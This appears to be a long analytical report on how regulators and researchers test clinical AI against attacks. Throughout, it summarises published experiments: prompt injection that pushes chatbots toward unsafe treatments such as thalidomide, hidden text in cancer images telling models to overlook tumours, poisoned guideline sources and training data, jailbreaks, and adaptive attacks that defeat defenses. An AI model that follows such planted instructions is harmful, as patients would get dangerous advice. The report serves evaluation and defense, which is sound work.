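One classifier finds kidney cancer in microscope slides of tissue. Its developers trained it on images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US collection, and tested it on images from Aachen in Germany. They attacked it with six methods at three strengths each, and tried two kinds of training meant to make it resist attacks better. They reported attack success rates and the change in AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one.

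The other model detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on other images from that hospital and on a US collection. They measured how much AUROC changed with different patients and hospitals, but did not run adversarial attacks. Both groups tested robustness, but a regulator could learn almost nothing about one group's result from the other's.

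The comparison by Tamponi and colleagues shows only that two research groups asked different questions, which is not enough to conclude that the two products need different tests. A kidney cancer classifier can fail on slides from an unfamiliar laboratory, and an attacker who could alter a slide file could presumably alter an X-ray file too. A regulator reviewing either product would want to know about both problems. The context might change how much weight each result deserves, but it's a weak reason for leaving one out.

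Dependence on context also makes results harder to compare. Suppose one chatbot maker decides that typing errors are the main threat and reports a 1% failure rate, while another tests hidden text and reports 6%. The second chatbot may still be safer. If every manufacturer can choose the changes its product must withstand, most will find a defensible reason to choose easy ones. Tamponi and colleagues also worry about arbitrary choices, and propose a layered system to reduce them. General standards would supply principles and terms, and domain-specific standards would identify the relevant risks. The standards organizations would also maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, to which manufacturers could propose additions. Tamponi and colleagues want the repository to be easy to update because benchmarks can become obsolete within months.

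Regulators could use this approach if the context were defined for each type of device rather than for each manufacturer. Two chatbots that advise the same patients and read the same kinds of documents face nearly the same threats, so a standards body could give them the same cases and scoring rules without having to compare either one with a kidney cancer classifier. However, a general-purpose repository that didn't fix the tests for each device type would give manufacturers more easy tests to choose from.

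The dependence on the model is harder to handle. Using identical attacks can overstate the safety of products that happen to resist them, but scores from attacks adapted to each product are not directly comparable. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the harm, the attacker's access and the number of attempts, and let the attack vary. Regulators could then compare how well two chatbots withstand the same amount of effort.

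### The UK's AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has looked at how such tests relate to ordinary use. Its AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised program in which developers and the regulator try out products and rules together. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and included seven products chosen from 51 applications, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

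One of them was TORTUS, which listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. Its developer tested two safety mechanisms, first in a virtual environment and then in a shadow run under real clinical conditions. The first mechanism, which removes invented content, worked in both settings. The second, a guardrail against prompt injection, made the notes significantly less likely to go beyond the product's intended purpose in the virtual tests. It had no significant effect in the shadow run, because the users weren't trying to manipulate the system.

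The MHRA also reports that about 39% of real-world notes contained out-of-scope material without active guardrails and 20% with them. Nobody was attacking the system when it produced these notes. The guardrails' larger effect here seems to conflict with the previous result, but it may come from using them in combination.

The MHRA's expert committee concluded that manufacturers may wrongly treat synthetic or adversarial tests as sufficient evidence of real-world performance, and so prepare for conditions that rarely occur. This is a good reason not to submit an adversarial benchmark alone. The guardrail could still be useful even if it has no measurable effect during a period without attacks. TORTUS's users were clinicians with little reason to deceive it, but some of the triage chatbot's users would have a reason, and the letters they upload could come from anyone.

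The MHRA wants pass marks to be clinically meaningful as well as statistically detectable. Some committee members thought automated transcription should make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy in their own notes. Participants preferred a framework that combined the frequency and severity of errors, rather than a single precision score.

The Airlock has not created a test that manufacturers can rely on. The MHRA states that the report is not formal guidance. The Airlock's third phase has £1.2 million a year in funding for 2026–2029, and one of its aims is to turn the findings into guidance, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

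### South Korea's guidance

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published guidance for generative AI devices in January 2025, covering which products count, how to manage risk over a product's life and how to evaluate performance (Kwon, 2025, *Regulatory Update on Medical Devices in the Republic of Korea*). The law firm Shin & Kim's *식약처, 세계 최초 생성형 인공지능 의료기기 허가·심사 가이드라인 발표* (2025) describes separate review criteria for applications that contain a medical foundation model and for those that use a foundation model without containing it. A chatbot that accesses its licensed model through an online service seems to belong in the second group.

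Manufacturers manage the risks under ISO 14971. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, a comparison of Korean, US and European documents, lists the guidance's example hazards, including hallucination, inconsistent or irrelevant answers, missing signs of uncertainty, domain shift and data drift. All of these can happen without an attacker, so tests for them wouldn't show whether the chatbot follows instructions in hidden text.

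Attacks fit better under the ministry's separate cybersecurity guidance, which it revised in November 2024. Kwon reports that the revision raised the number of requirements from 15 to 35 to match international standards. The main headings are conventional ones, such as authentication, system integrity and data confidentiality. A chatbot could meet the requirements under these headings and still follow an instruction in a letter that an authenticated patient uploaded.

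South Korea may be more open than the FDA to results for a bare model. Under the Digital Medical Products Act, in force since January 24, 2025, the ministry can accept several kinds of health data, where it previously accepted only clinical trials on patients. Kwon's examples include real-world evidence and performance evaluations of components. A benchmark score for the licensed model might qualify as a component evaluation.

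The table compares the legal effect of a test in each place. China, where testers use sealed databases, works differently.

| Jurisdiction | Who writes the test | Who runs it | What passing buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A standards body, a tool developer or the manufacturer | The manufacturer or a test laboratory | With a recognized standard, part of a requirement; the FDA still judges the whole device |
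| EU, Medical Device Regulation | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for a harmonized standard; otherwise usually the manufacturer | The manufacturer; a notified body reviews the results | With a harmonized standard, a presumption of conformity; otherwise evidence for the notified body to weigh |
| EU, AI Act Article 15 (devices from August 2, 2028) | CEN and CENELEC, which have not finished a robustness standard | The manufacturer; a notified body reviews the results | No presumption until the Official Journal lists a relevant standard |
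| Great Britain | Usually the manufacturer | The manufacturer, in a few cases within the Airlock | Evidence for review; the Airlock's findings have no formal force |
| South Korea | The manufacturer, following the ministry's guidance | The manufacturer; the ministry reviews the results | Evidence toward approval |

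## Experiments that attack clinical AI

The regulators compared above mostly let manufacturers choose their own attack tests. Academic researchers have published dozens of experiments that a manufacturer could copy or a reviewer could cite, and many of the attacks worked in nearly all of them. But the researchers attacked different systems, gave the attacker different access and counted different things as failures, so the attacks' success rates are hard to compare.

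### Small changes to images

In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues used such changes to mislead medical classifiers for chest X-rays and diabetic eye disease. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) gives two examples of how attackers can profit from such attacks, a fraudulent insurance claim that a model accepts and an altered scan that automated screening misses. In both cases, the attacker could be someone with legitimate access to the file.

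Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, trained a classifier to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs on chest X-rays. It was right on 89.3% of 150 unaltered test images. They then used the classifier's internal parameters to change each pixel by at most 2.1% of the brightness range, and accuracy fell to 62.0%. It did worst on healthy patients, labeling 24 of 50 as having pneumonia. It also mistook COVID-19 for another pneumonia in 13 of 50 patients. The attack was designed to cause any wrong answer, but a real attacker would probably want a particular one.

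The attack changes each pixel in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and random noise of the same size usually does much less harm. Gabriel and Yusuf's suggestion that clinical systems may already be failing this way therefore doesn't follow from the fact that scanners and file compression introduce changes of similar size. The classifier was also trained on only 600 images, so the result is weak evidence about any commercial product.

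Even ordinary variation in images can seriously degrade a model's performance. In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) audited a melanoma classifier that had done very well in a 2020 competition. Modest changes in brightness reduced the share of melanomas it detected from 59% to 47%.

### Hidden instructions and invented facts

An attacker can manipulate a chatbot using text alone. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran one of the experiments closest to the triage chatbot. They simulated conversations in which a patient describes a complaint, asks for treatment and then asks whether it is safe. They altered the treatment request before it reached the model, as malicious browser software might, by adding instructions to recommend a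 particular bad treatment. The 12 scenarios ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

Lee and colleagues ran each scenario three times on three small commercial models. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the unsafe recommendation at the main decision point. The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). Without an attack, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in 4 of 108. Two turns after the decision point, once the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe recommendation persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

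Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on the larger GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, five times each, and succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts. Fifteen conversations about one drug show that these models can fail but are far too few to estimate how often they do.

Lee and colleagues' breakdown of results by harm level contains an error. They report 33 successes in 36 conversations for the most dangerous scenarios, but they ran five such scenarios nine times each, which makes 45 conversations. The figures for the top two harm levels seem to have been swapped. Correcting this changes the success rate only from 92% to 93%, but the wrong figure is in the abstract, where a busy reviewer would look.

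The threat model is a bigger weakness, because software that can rewrite a patient's message in the browser can usually rewrite the reply as well. This attacker could therefore show the patient any advice without fooling the model. Lee and colleagues argue that an attacker's instructions could also reach the model through health records or patient documents, where the attacker controls only what the model reads. That route is more worrying for the triage chatbot, but they did not test it.

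A false statement can mislead a model without any instruction. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. A model failed if it elaborated on the invented detail. Failure rates ranged from 50% to 82% across six models and their settings. Adding an instruction designed to reduce such errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the best model's from 53% to 23%.

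Elaborating on an invented test isn't always harmful. The triage chatbot could discuss a blood test that doesn't exist and still tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. Its manufacturer would learn more by counting how often the invented test changed the urgency of the chatbot's advice. An ordinary mistake, such as a mistyped test name in a letter, could have the same effect.

Users can themselves attack a model by jailbreaking it, which *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes as trying to get around its safeguards through role-play, hypothetical framing or unusual wording. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* describes a test in which researchers asked models to generate disinformation and found all of them substantially vulnerable. Writing false health articles on request is a different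 failure for a triage chatbot from underestimating a heart attack, so a single attack success rate shouldn't cover both.

### Text inside medical images

Some models read both images and text, so an image can carry an instruction. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) collected CT scans, skin photographs, tissue slides and other images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They asked four models to describe the images and added an instruction to overlook the cancer, sometimes in text too faint or small for a person to notice easily. Hospitals often receive scans from outside practices, so an attacker might be able to plant such an instruction without breaking into the hospital.

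| Model | Cancers missed, no attack | Cancers missed, under attack | Published attack success rate | Published rate as a share of cancers found without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% | 86% |

Clusmann and colleagues defined the attack success rate as roughly the rise in missed cancers, in percentage points. Reka Core's rate is lower than GPT-4o's because it missed 41% of the cancers before any attack, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. The last column shows the published rate divided by the share of cancers each model found without an attack, and on this measure the two models are equal. Neither measure is comparable with the 94.4% in the study of medical advice, which was calculated over all attacked conversations.

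All 18 patients had cancer, which is a serious gap in the design. A model that called every image cancerous would have had a perfect score with or without an attack. An evaluator would need healthy images and a count of false alarms to detect such a model.

The models date from 2024, so the figures are not a guide to current products. The method is still useful, especially because Clusmann and colleagues also tested defenses. They told the models to behave ethically, had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and tried both together. None of these defenses helped three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction alone cut the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

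### Agents and tampered sources

An AI agent carries out several steps by itself, such as searching for guidelines, choosing one and acting on it. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested how models choose between guidelines. They gave each of 21 models 500 hospital cases, each with an authentic guideline excerpt and a version the researchers had altered. The models picked the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

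The order of the two guideline versions had more effect than their content. The models chose whichever came first 73% of the time. They failed in 63.3% of decisions when the altered version was first and in 17.7% when it was second. Omar and colleagues randomized the order, but a manufacturer could have reported the lower figure from the same texts by always putting the altered version second.

The most dangerous alterations were also among the hardest for models to spot. Models chose a guideline with a missing drug warning 61.7% of the time, but chose one marked as out of date only 11.9% of the time. These rates need checking because the decisions listed by type of alteration add up to 12,002, which is more decisions than Omar and colleagues collected.

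The experiment covers only one step of an agent's work. The models had no search tools or memory and had to choose one of the two excerpts, whereas a real agent might consult a third source or ask a person. The result is still relevant to the triage chatbot because its manufacturer adds reference material to the licensed model, and anyone who could edit that material could affect the advice to every patient.

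Attackers can also tamper with training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so good scores on those benchmarks cannot replace adversarial testing.

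### Benchmarks built for reuse

Few research groups have packaged their attacks for others to run on new models. *VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025) does this for models that interpret chest X-rays. It contains ten families of text attack, including injected instructions, attempts to extract patient data and pressure to leave out warnings. It also alters the images in six ways, such as adding noise, overlaying patterns and hiding data in the pixels. There are more than 30,000 test cases, and the code is public. Two language models grade each response from 0 to 4 on eight dimensions, such as misinformation and effect on medical decisions. The total, from 0 to 32, places the tested model in one of four risk tiers.

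Sadanandan and Behzadan report their results in standard deviations of the graders' scores. Across five models, attacks raised the score for persistence (how long an attack's effects last) by 0.90 standard deviations and the score for prompt injection by 0.74. The average rise was 0.75 for Llama 3.2, the most vulnerable model, and 0.32 for GPT-4o. A rise of 0.32 standard deviations doesn't show whether a model would overlook a collapsed lung once in ten attacks or once in a thousand, so a regulator couldn't base an acceptance criterion on it.

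The ranking is also doubtful. Sadanandan and Behzadan chose their text attacks by trying candidates on Llama 3.2 and keeping those that affected it most, so it's not surprising that Llama 3.2 ranked worst.

The grading is the weakest part of the benchmark. Sadanandan and Behzadan report a correlation between the two graders above 0.82 on every dimension in their methods, but a range of 0.22 to 0.76 in their results. They also report that the graders differed by an average of 3.06 to 6.32 points, although two scores between 0 and 4 can't differ by more than 4. They give the number of source images as 5,000 in one place and 3,500 in another, and their scoring table has no tier for a total score of exactly 21. Regulators would have many questions about these problems in a manufacturer's premarket submission. But because the code is public, outsiders can rerun the benchmark and find out which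 figures are right, which they couldn't do with a manufacturer's private test.

*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 690 scenarios, chosen at random from 1,500 that three clinicians wrote. The scenarios fall into nine domains, including clinical accuracy, privacy and bias. Many contain changes meant to confuse a model, such as missing context, conflicting details or a different patient background. Graders scored each response from 0 to 1 using a rubric with seven dimensions.

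Average scores ranged from 0.791 to 0.984, but Feier and colleagues argue that the worst score is more important. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored 0 on at least one scenario. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, averaged 0.887 but never scored below 0.53. A reviewer who looked only at the worst score would prefer the older model. One response and one grade are weak evidence for that preference, so an evaluator should rerun the failed scenario before relying on the result. Still, Feier and colleagues are right that an average can hide a dangerous answer about chest pain.

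The grading falls short of the independence the FDA is considering. GPT-5 graded all the responses first, including its own, and came second with a score of 0.979. People then reviewed about 10% of the responses, including all the high-risk ones, and found that the automated grades were too generous when a kind tone disguised a missing safety step. All nine authors work for John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company.

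Most of the confusing changes happen in clinics even without an attacker, so a high score is weak evidence that a model resists attack. The average also mixes unrelated skills. Some of the lowest scores were for medical coding and billing, and a chatbot could raise its average by improving at billing while getting worse at triage.

Eniolade's benchmark tests whether AI agents can carry out a security audit. Each agent receives a clinical prediction model, patient data and written instructions for four tests, and must write the code, run it and calculate an overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each succeeded in all 18 attempts, at a total cost of $12 for Claude and $8 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o succeeded in 11 of 18. Eniolade used small models that predict breast cancer or death in intensive care, and nobody has independently validated the scoring formula, which comes from his own earlier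 paper. Even so, if an audit costs under a dollar to run, manufacturers have little excuse for not repeating it after every update, although an agent that follows written instructions isn't looking for new ways to attack.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Two failure rates show the difference between a fixed benchmark and an adaptive attack, which the attacker tailors to the product. Suppose a benchmark has $n$ cases with one attack each, $a_i$, and let $F(a)$ equal 1 if the product fails under attack $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. The fixed attack success rate is

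$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(a_i).$$

An adaptive attacker can choose any attack from $A_i$, the set that the threat model allows for case $i$. The worst-case rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a \in A_i} F(a).$$

If $A_i$ includes the benchmark's own attack, the second rate can't be lower than the first. A fixed benchmark therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case rate for these cases, and the true worst-case rate could be much higher. Adaptive tests usually get closer to it but still fall short, because evaluators run out of time and ideas.

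Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, shows how much the choice of attack can matter. Liu attacked a system that chooses health questions one at a time and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. The attacker could see the system's internal parameters. To keep the altered answers believable, Liu applied 247 medical rules, such as requiring pregnant patients to be women aged 15 to 50. A simple one-step attack succeeded 33.1% of the time, and a stronger one called AutoAttack succeeded 64.7% of the time. Both attacks targeted the same system, so a manufacturer could have roughly halved its reported failure rate by choosing the weaker one.

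AutoAttack combines four attack methods and needs no manual tuning, which makes results from different evaluators easier to compare. It is the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020 for image classifiers designed to resist attack. The code and the original photographs are public, but AutoAttack alters the photographs anew for each classifier, so memorizing old alterations doesn't help. The leaderboard can also include results from better attacks that people find against particular classifiers.

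RobustBench shows that an open benchmark doesn't have to use a fixed set of attacks. But a version for clinical chatbots would be hard to build. AutoAttack, the standard attack in RobustBench, alters numerical inputs and strictly limits how much each number can change. Nobody has an equivalent limit for a discharge letter. Most of AutoAttack's methods also need the model's internal parameters, which the triage chatbot's manufacturer doesn't have.

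Defenses that pass fixed tests have often failed against stronger attacks. Carlini and Wagner showed this in 2017 for many proposed defenses, as Eniolade recounts. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, bypassed all 13 published defenses they examined, even though the developers had tried to test adaptively. Defenses for language models have done no better so far. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Developers tend to test a defense against the attacks they had in mind when building it, so the low rates don't necessarily mean they were careless or dishonest.

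The clinical defenses described above have had only the easier kind of test, against attacks that weren't designed to overcome them. Gabriel and Yusuf had their classifier vote over several slightly shifted or flipped copies of each altered X-ray, which raised accuracy from 61.3% to 72.7%. But they had designed the alterations to fool the classifier without voting, and an attacker who knew about the voting could probably do better. (Blurring the images, another of their defenses, reduced accuracy to 34.7%, and they give no result for a third.) Similarly, the ethical instruction stopped some of the attacks that hid text in cancer images, and the cautionary instruction stopped some that used invented details, but nobody rewrote the text or the details to overcome those instructions.

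In tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. After they refined the attack, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a newer and larger model from the same company, recommended it in four of five. Because they changed both the model and the attack, it's impossible to say which made the difference. But refining the attack is realistic, since real attackers also try again after a refusal.

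An open set of 400 misleading letters is better at revealing a triage chatbot's weaknesses than at proving that it is robust. If the chatbot fails on 60 of them, its manufacturer has a problem regardless of any argument about adaptive attacks. Passing all 400 shows only that the chatbot resists those letters, and someone may need only an afternoon to write a new one that misleads it.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

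Some clinicians doubt that experiments like these are very informative about medical practice. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that tested whether language models cope with difficult inputs. Only 11 used situations that a practicing clinician might plausibly create. The reviewers judged 19 implausible, 15 of them because the input was deliberately deceptive, and put the other three in a mixed category. The implausible group includes VSF-Med, the tests with cancer images and invented details, and an earlier version of the medical advice study. Chang and colleagues consider such tests essential for finding weaknesses, but conclude that the current evidence can't support decisions about deployment.

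The experiments show that clinical models fail under attack and that evaluators can measure the failures. However, none of the researchers counted attacks in real clinics, and they mostly attacked models without the filters and human checks that a finished product might have. The UK's TORTUS trial did run a guardrail in a clinic, but nobody attacked it there. No patient acted on any of the bad advice, so the link between a successful attack and an injury is still an assumption.

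Chang and colleagues' main category, deceptive inputs, is harder to accept. They define these as inputs "that would not arise in real clinical interactions", which assumes that nobody will attack. That may be true of most clinicians, but patients who want faster care, companies that want to sell a drug and people committing insurance fraud have a reason to deceive a clinical AI system.

A failure's rarity also offers little protection when an attacker can choose when to trigger it, as in the FDA's example of the sporadic software defect. If the triage chatbot misread a sentence that appears by chance in one in a million letters, someone who discovered this could hide the sentence in a busy clinic's letter template. Every patient who uploaded a letter from that clinic would then get bad advice, perhaps for weeks before anyone noticed.

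Under this argument, some laboratory attacks are still more urgent than others. Hidden text in a referral letter should rank well above the pixel attack on chest X-rays because it is easier to exploit, even if no clinic has ever reported a case.

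## Whether passing a test predicts safe use

A regulator who relies on an attack benchmark must assume that results on test cases carry over to patients. Researchers have examined that assumption for ordinary medical benchmarks, which test knowledge and reasoning without an attacker. Device regulators have seen it fail for the pulse oximeter.

### Construct validity and external validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its developers say it measures. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from psychology and illustrates it with a depression questionnaire. A questionnaire that asked mostly about sleep and appetite might still predict some outcomes of depression, but it would neglect low mood. A patient who slept badly because of back pain could score as depressed.

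External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people and conditions outside the test. A pulse oximeter, for example, estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and manufacturers usually check its accuracy on healthy volunteers. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device*, which used this method, acknowledges that testing healthy volunteers provides no information about patients with low blood pressure or diseased arteries, whose fingers get less blood.

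The 400-case benchmark for triage chatbots could fail in both ways. A chatbot that couldn't read the attached documents would ignore every hidden instruction and get an excellent score for resisting attacks. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) describes a similar problem in heavily compressed models, which can look stable under stress because they fail to register it. It recommends reporting both a model's accuracy and how well it extracts information, and treating a model that falls below a minimum level of extraction as unfit for clinical use, however stable its answers. For the triage benchmark, this would mean adding letters that contain genuine, urgent information and checking that the chatbot's advice changes. External validity would be poor if the 400 letters were all neatly typed but most patients uploaded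 photographs.

Alaa and colleagues want developers to test the validity of benchmarks. MedQA, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A hospital could match these questions to similar patients in its records and check whether a model's score on the questions predicts its accuracy on the patients. When Alaa and colleagues ran such checks on clinical data, they found significant gaps in the validity of popular benchmarks. An attack benchmark is harder to check this way because hospitals have few recorded attacks to compare it with. The nearest substitute is probably to test whether products with good scores also take penetration testers longer to break.

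Few benchmark developers do this kind of work. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 reviewers examined 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), and 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever items are easiest to get. Exam questions are easy to get, and in the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years, Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of the studies used public benchmarks based on medical exams.

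### Changed questions

If a model understands a medical question, its answer should depend on the medical facts, not the form of the question. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested this with six models on questions that pair a short case with a medical image. They first removed the images. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from JAMA, another medical journal. A high score on the JAMA questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read medical images.

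Gu and colleagues then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would score 20%, but GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images. It may have memorized some questions or learned which answers tend to be correct. GPT-4o scored only 3.4%, mostly because it refused to answer, which is what a clinician would want but lowers its score on the benchmark.

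In the most worrying test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions whose answers depended closely on an image and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, but drops of more than 30 points suggest that the models had partly learned to associate particular questions with particular answers.

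The evidence that models are sensitive to option order is weaker. After the options were reordered, GPT-5 got 10 fewer of the 175 questions right without the image, when it was mostly guessing anyway, and 8 more right with the image. A regulator should care much more about the result with the image.

### Exam cases and patients

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones have more medical knowledge but still seem to have trouble applying it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on 1,536 items that physicians wrote in Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.975 to 0.997 on knowledge of guidelines, 0.292 to 0.658 on standardized clinical scenarios and 0.182 to 0.447 on real-world laboratory scenarios. Their ranking also changed from one kind of test to the next, so a buyer who chose the model with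 the best knowledge score might not get the best one for patients.

In real-world scenarios, the models averaged 0.770 for identifying clinical information, but only 0.165 for matching it to evidence and 0.160 for making recommendations. The low scores may partly reflect strict grading, since the benchmark links each medical criterion to a specific passage in a source. But a manufacturer that submitted only the 0.99 score for guideline knowledge would seriously mislead a reviewer.

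Patients also describe their illnesses less neatly than exam writers do. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* turned 1,273 MedQA cases into conversations with simulated patients. In ordinary conversations, each of the six models tested scored within 6 percentage points of its accuracy on the original questions. When the simulated patients had cognitive biases, accuracy fell markedly in all six. A biased patient using the triage chatbot might insist that their chest pain is only indigestion.

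Studies outside the laboratory support the same conclusion. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites four that found a large gap between results in evaluation and in deployment, including a randomized study from Oxford in which members of the public used language models to make medical decisions. It attributes the gap more to unstated assumptions than to bad benchmark design. For example, a developer who tests a chatbot on complete cases assumes that patients will mention everything important. Testing a thousand more complete cases would not check that assumption, but watching fifty patients use the chatbot might.

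### One correct answer and sixteen

Most benchmark scores are averages over single attempts, which hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how much they hide, using 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four, and within each family the task stays the same while details such as names or layout change.

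Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times on 18 models. Their strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to question $j$ in six runs, a family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

Occasional errors lower this measure sharply. A model that answers a question correctly in five of six runs has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but only a third of the possible sets of four runs are free of errors.

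The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. The table gives results for four of the 18 models. The third column shows what the strict score would have been if every answer had the same, independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Right on one try | Expected on all 16 if errors were random | Actual on all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
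| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 25.6% |

The actual scores are much better than the random ones because errors cluster on particular questions. But the clusters are small. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed only one of the four questions and got the other three right in every run. Passing one version of a question is therefore poor evidence that a model will pass another. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but rarely failed the other three.

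For the triage chatbot, a family could be one patient with chest pain described in four ways. A manufacturer could report both the average and the share of patients who get safe advice for every wording. An attacker would look for the one wording that fails, so this stricter measure is also closer to what a security reviewer needs.

The exact percentages don't transfer to medicine. None of the questions are clinical, and Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had failed during development, which makes failures more common than in ordinary use. Individual human raters also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and nobody tested whether they would be consistent across the variants.

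About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, a concern for any chatbot that reads photographed medication lists. Scores also depend heavily on how much a model reasons before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on the strict measure at low effort and 67.6% at its highest setting. A manufacturer could run a benchmark at the highest setting and sell the product with a cheaper one, so device reviewers should check that the two settings match.

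### Who grades the answers

Someone has to decide the right level of advice for each triage case, and free-text answers also need a judge. The best-known attempt to standardize this judgment is HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores health conversations against written criteria, such as whether a reply refers an emergency patient to care.

To check the grading, physicians judged whether replies met 34 of these criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion. Most pairs had only two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals, which are closest to the chatbot's job.

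Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would not reduce disagreement much, because differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the other 81.8% depended on the particular case or was noise. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Developers could therefore get more agreement by writing fuller cases. But real patients leave things out, so fuller cases would also make the test less realistic.

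Disagreement of this size can account for all the errors that a strict acceptance criterion allows. Suppose the clinicians who labeled the 400 triage cases rated 8 of them as more urgent than they were. A chatbot that gave perfect advice would appear to under-triage those 8 cases, or 2% of the total, which is the most a 2% limit allows.

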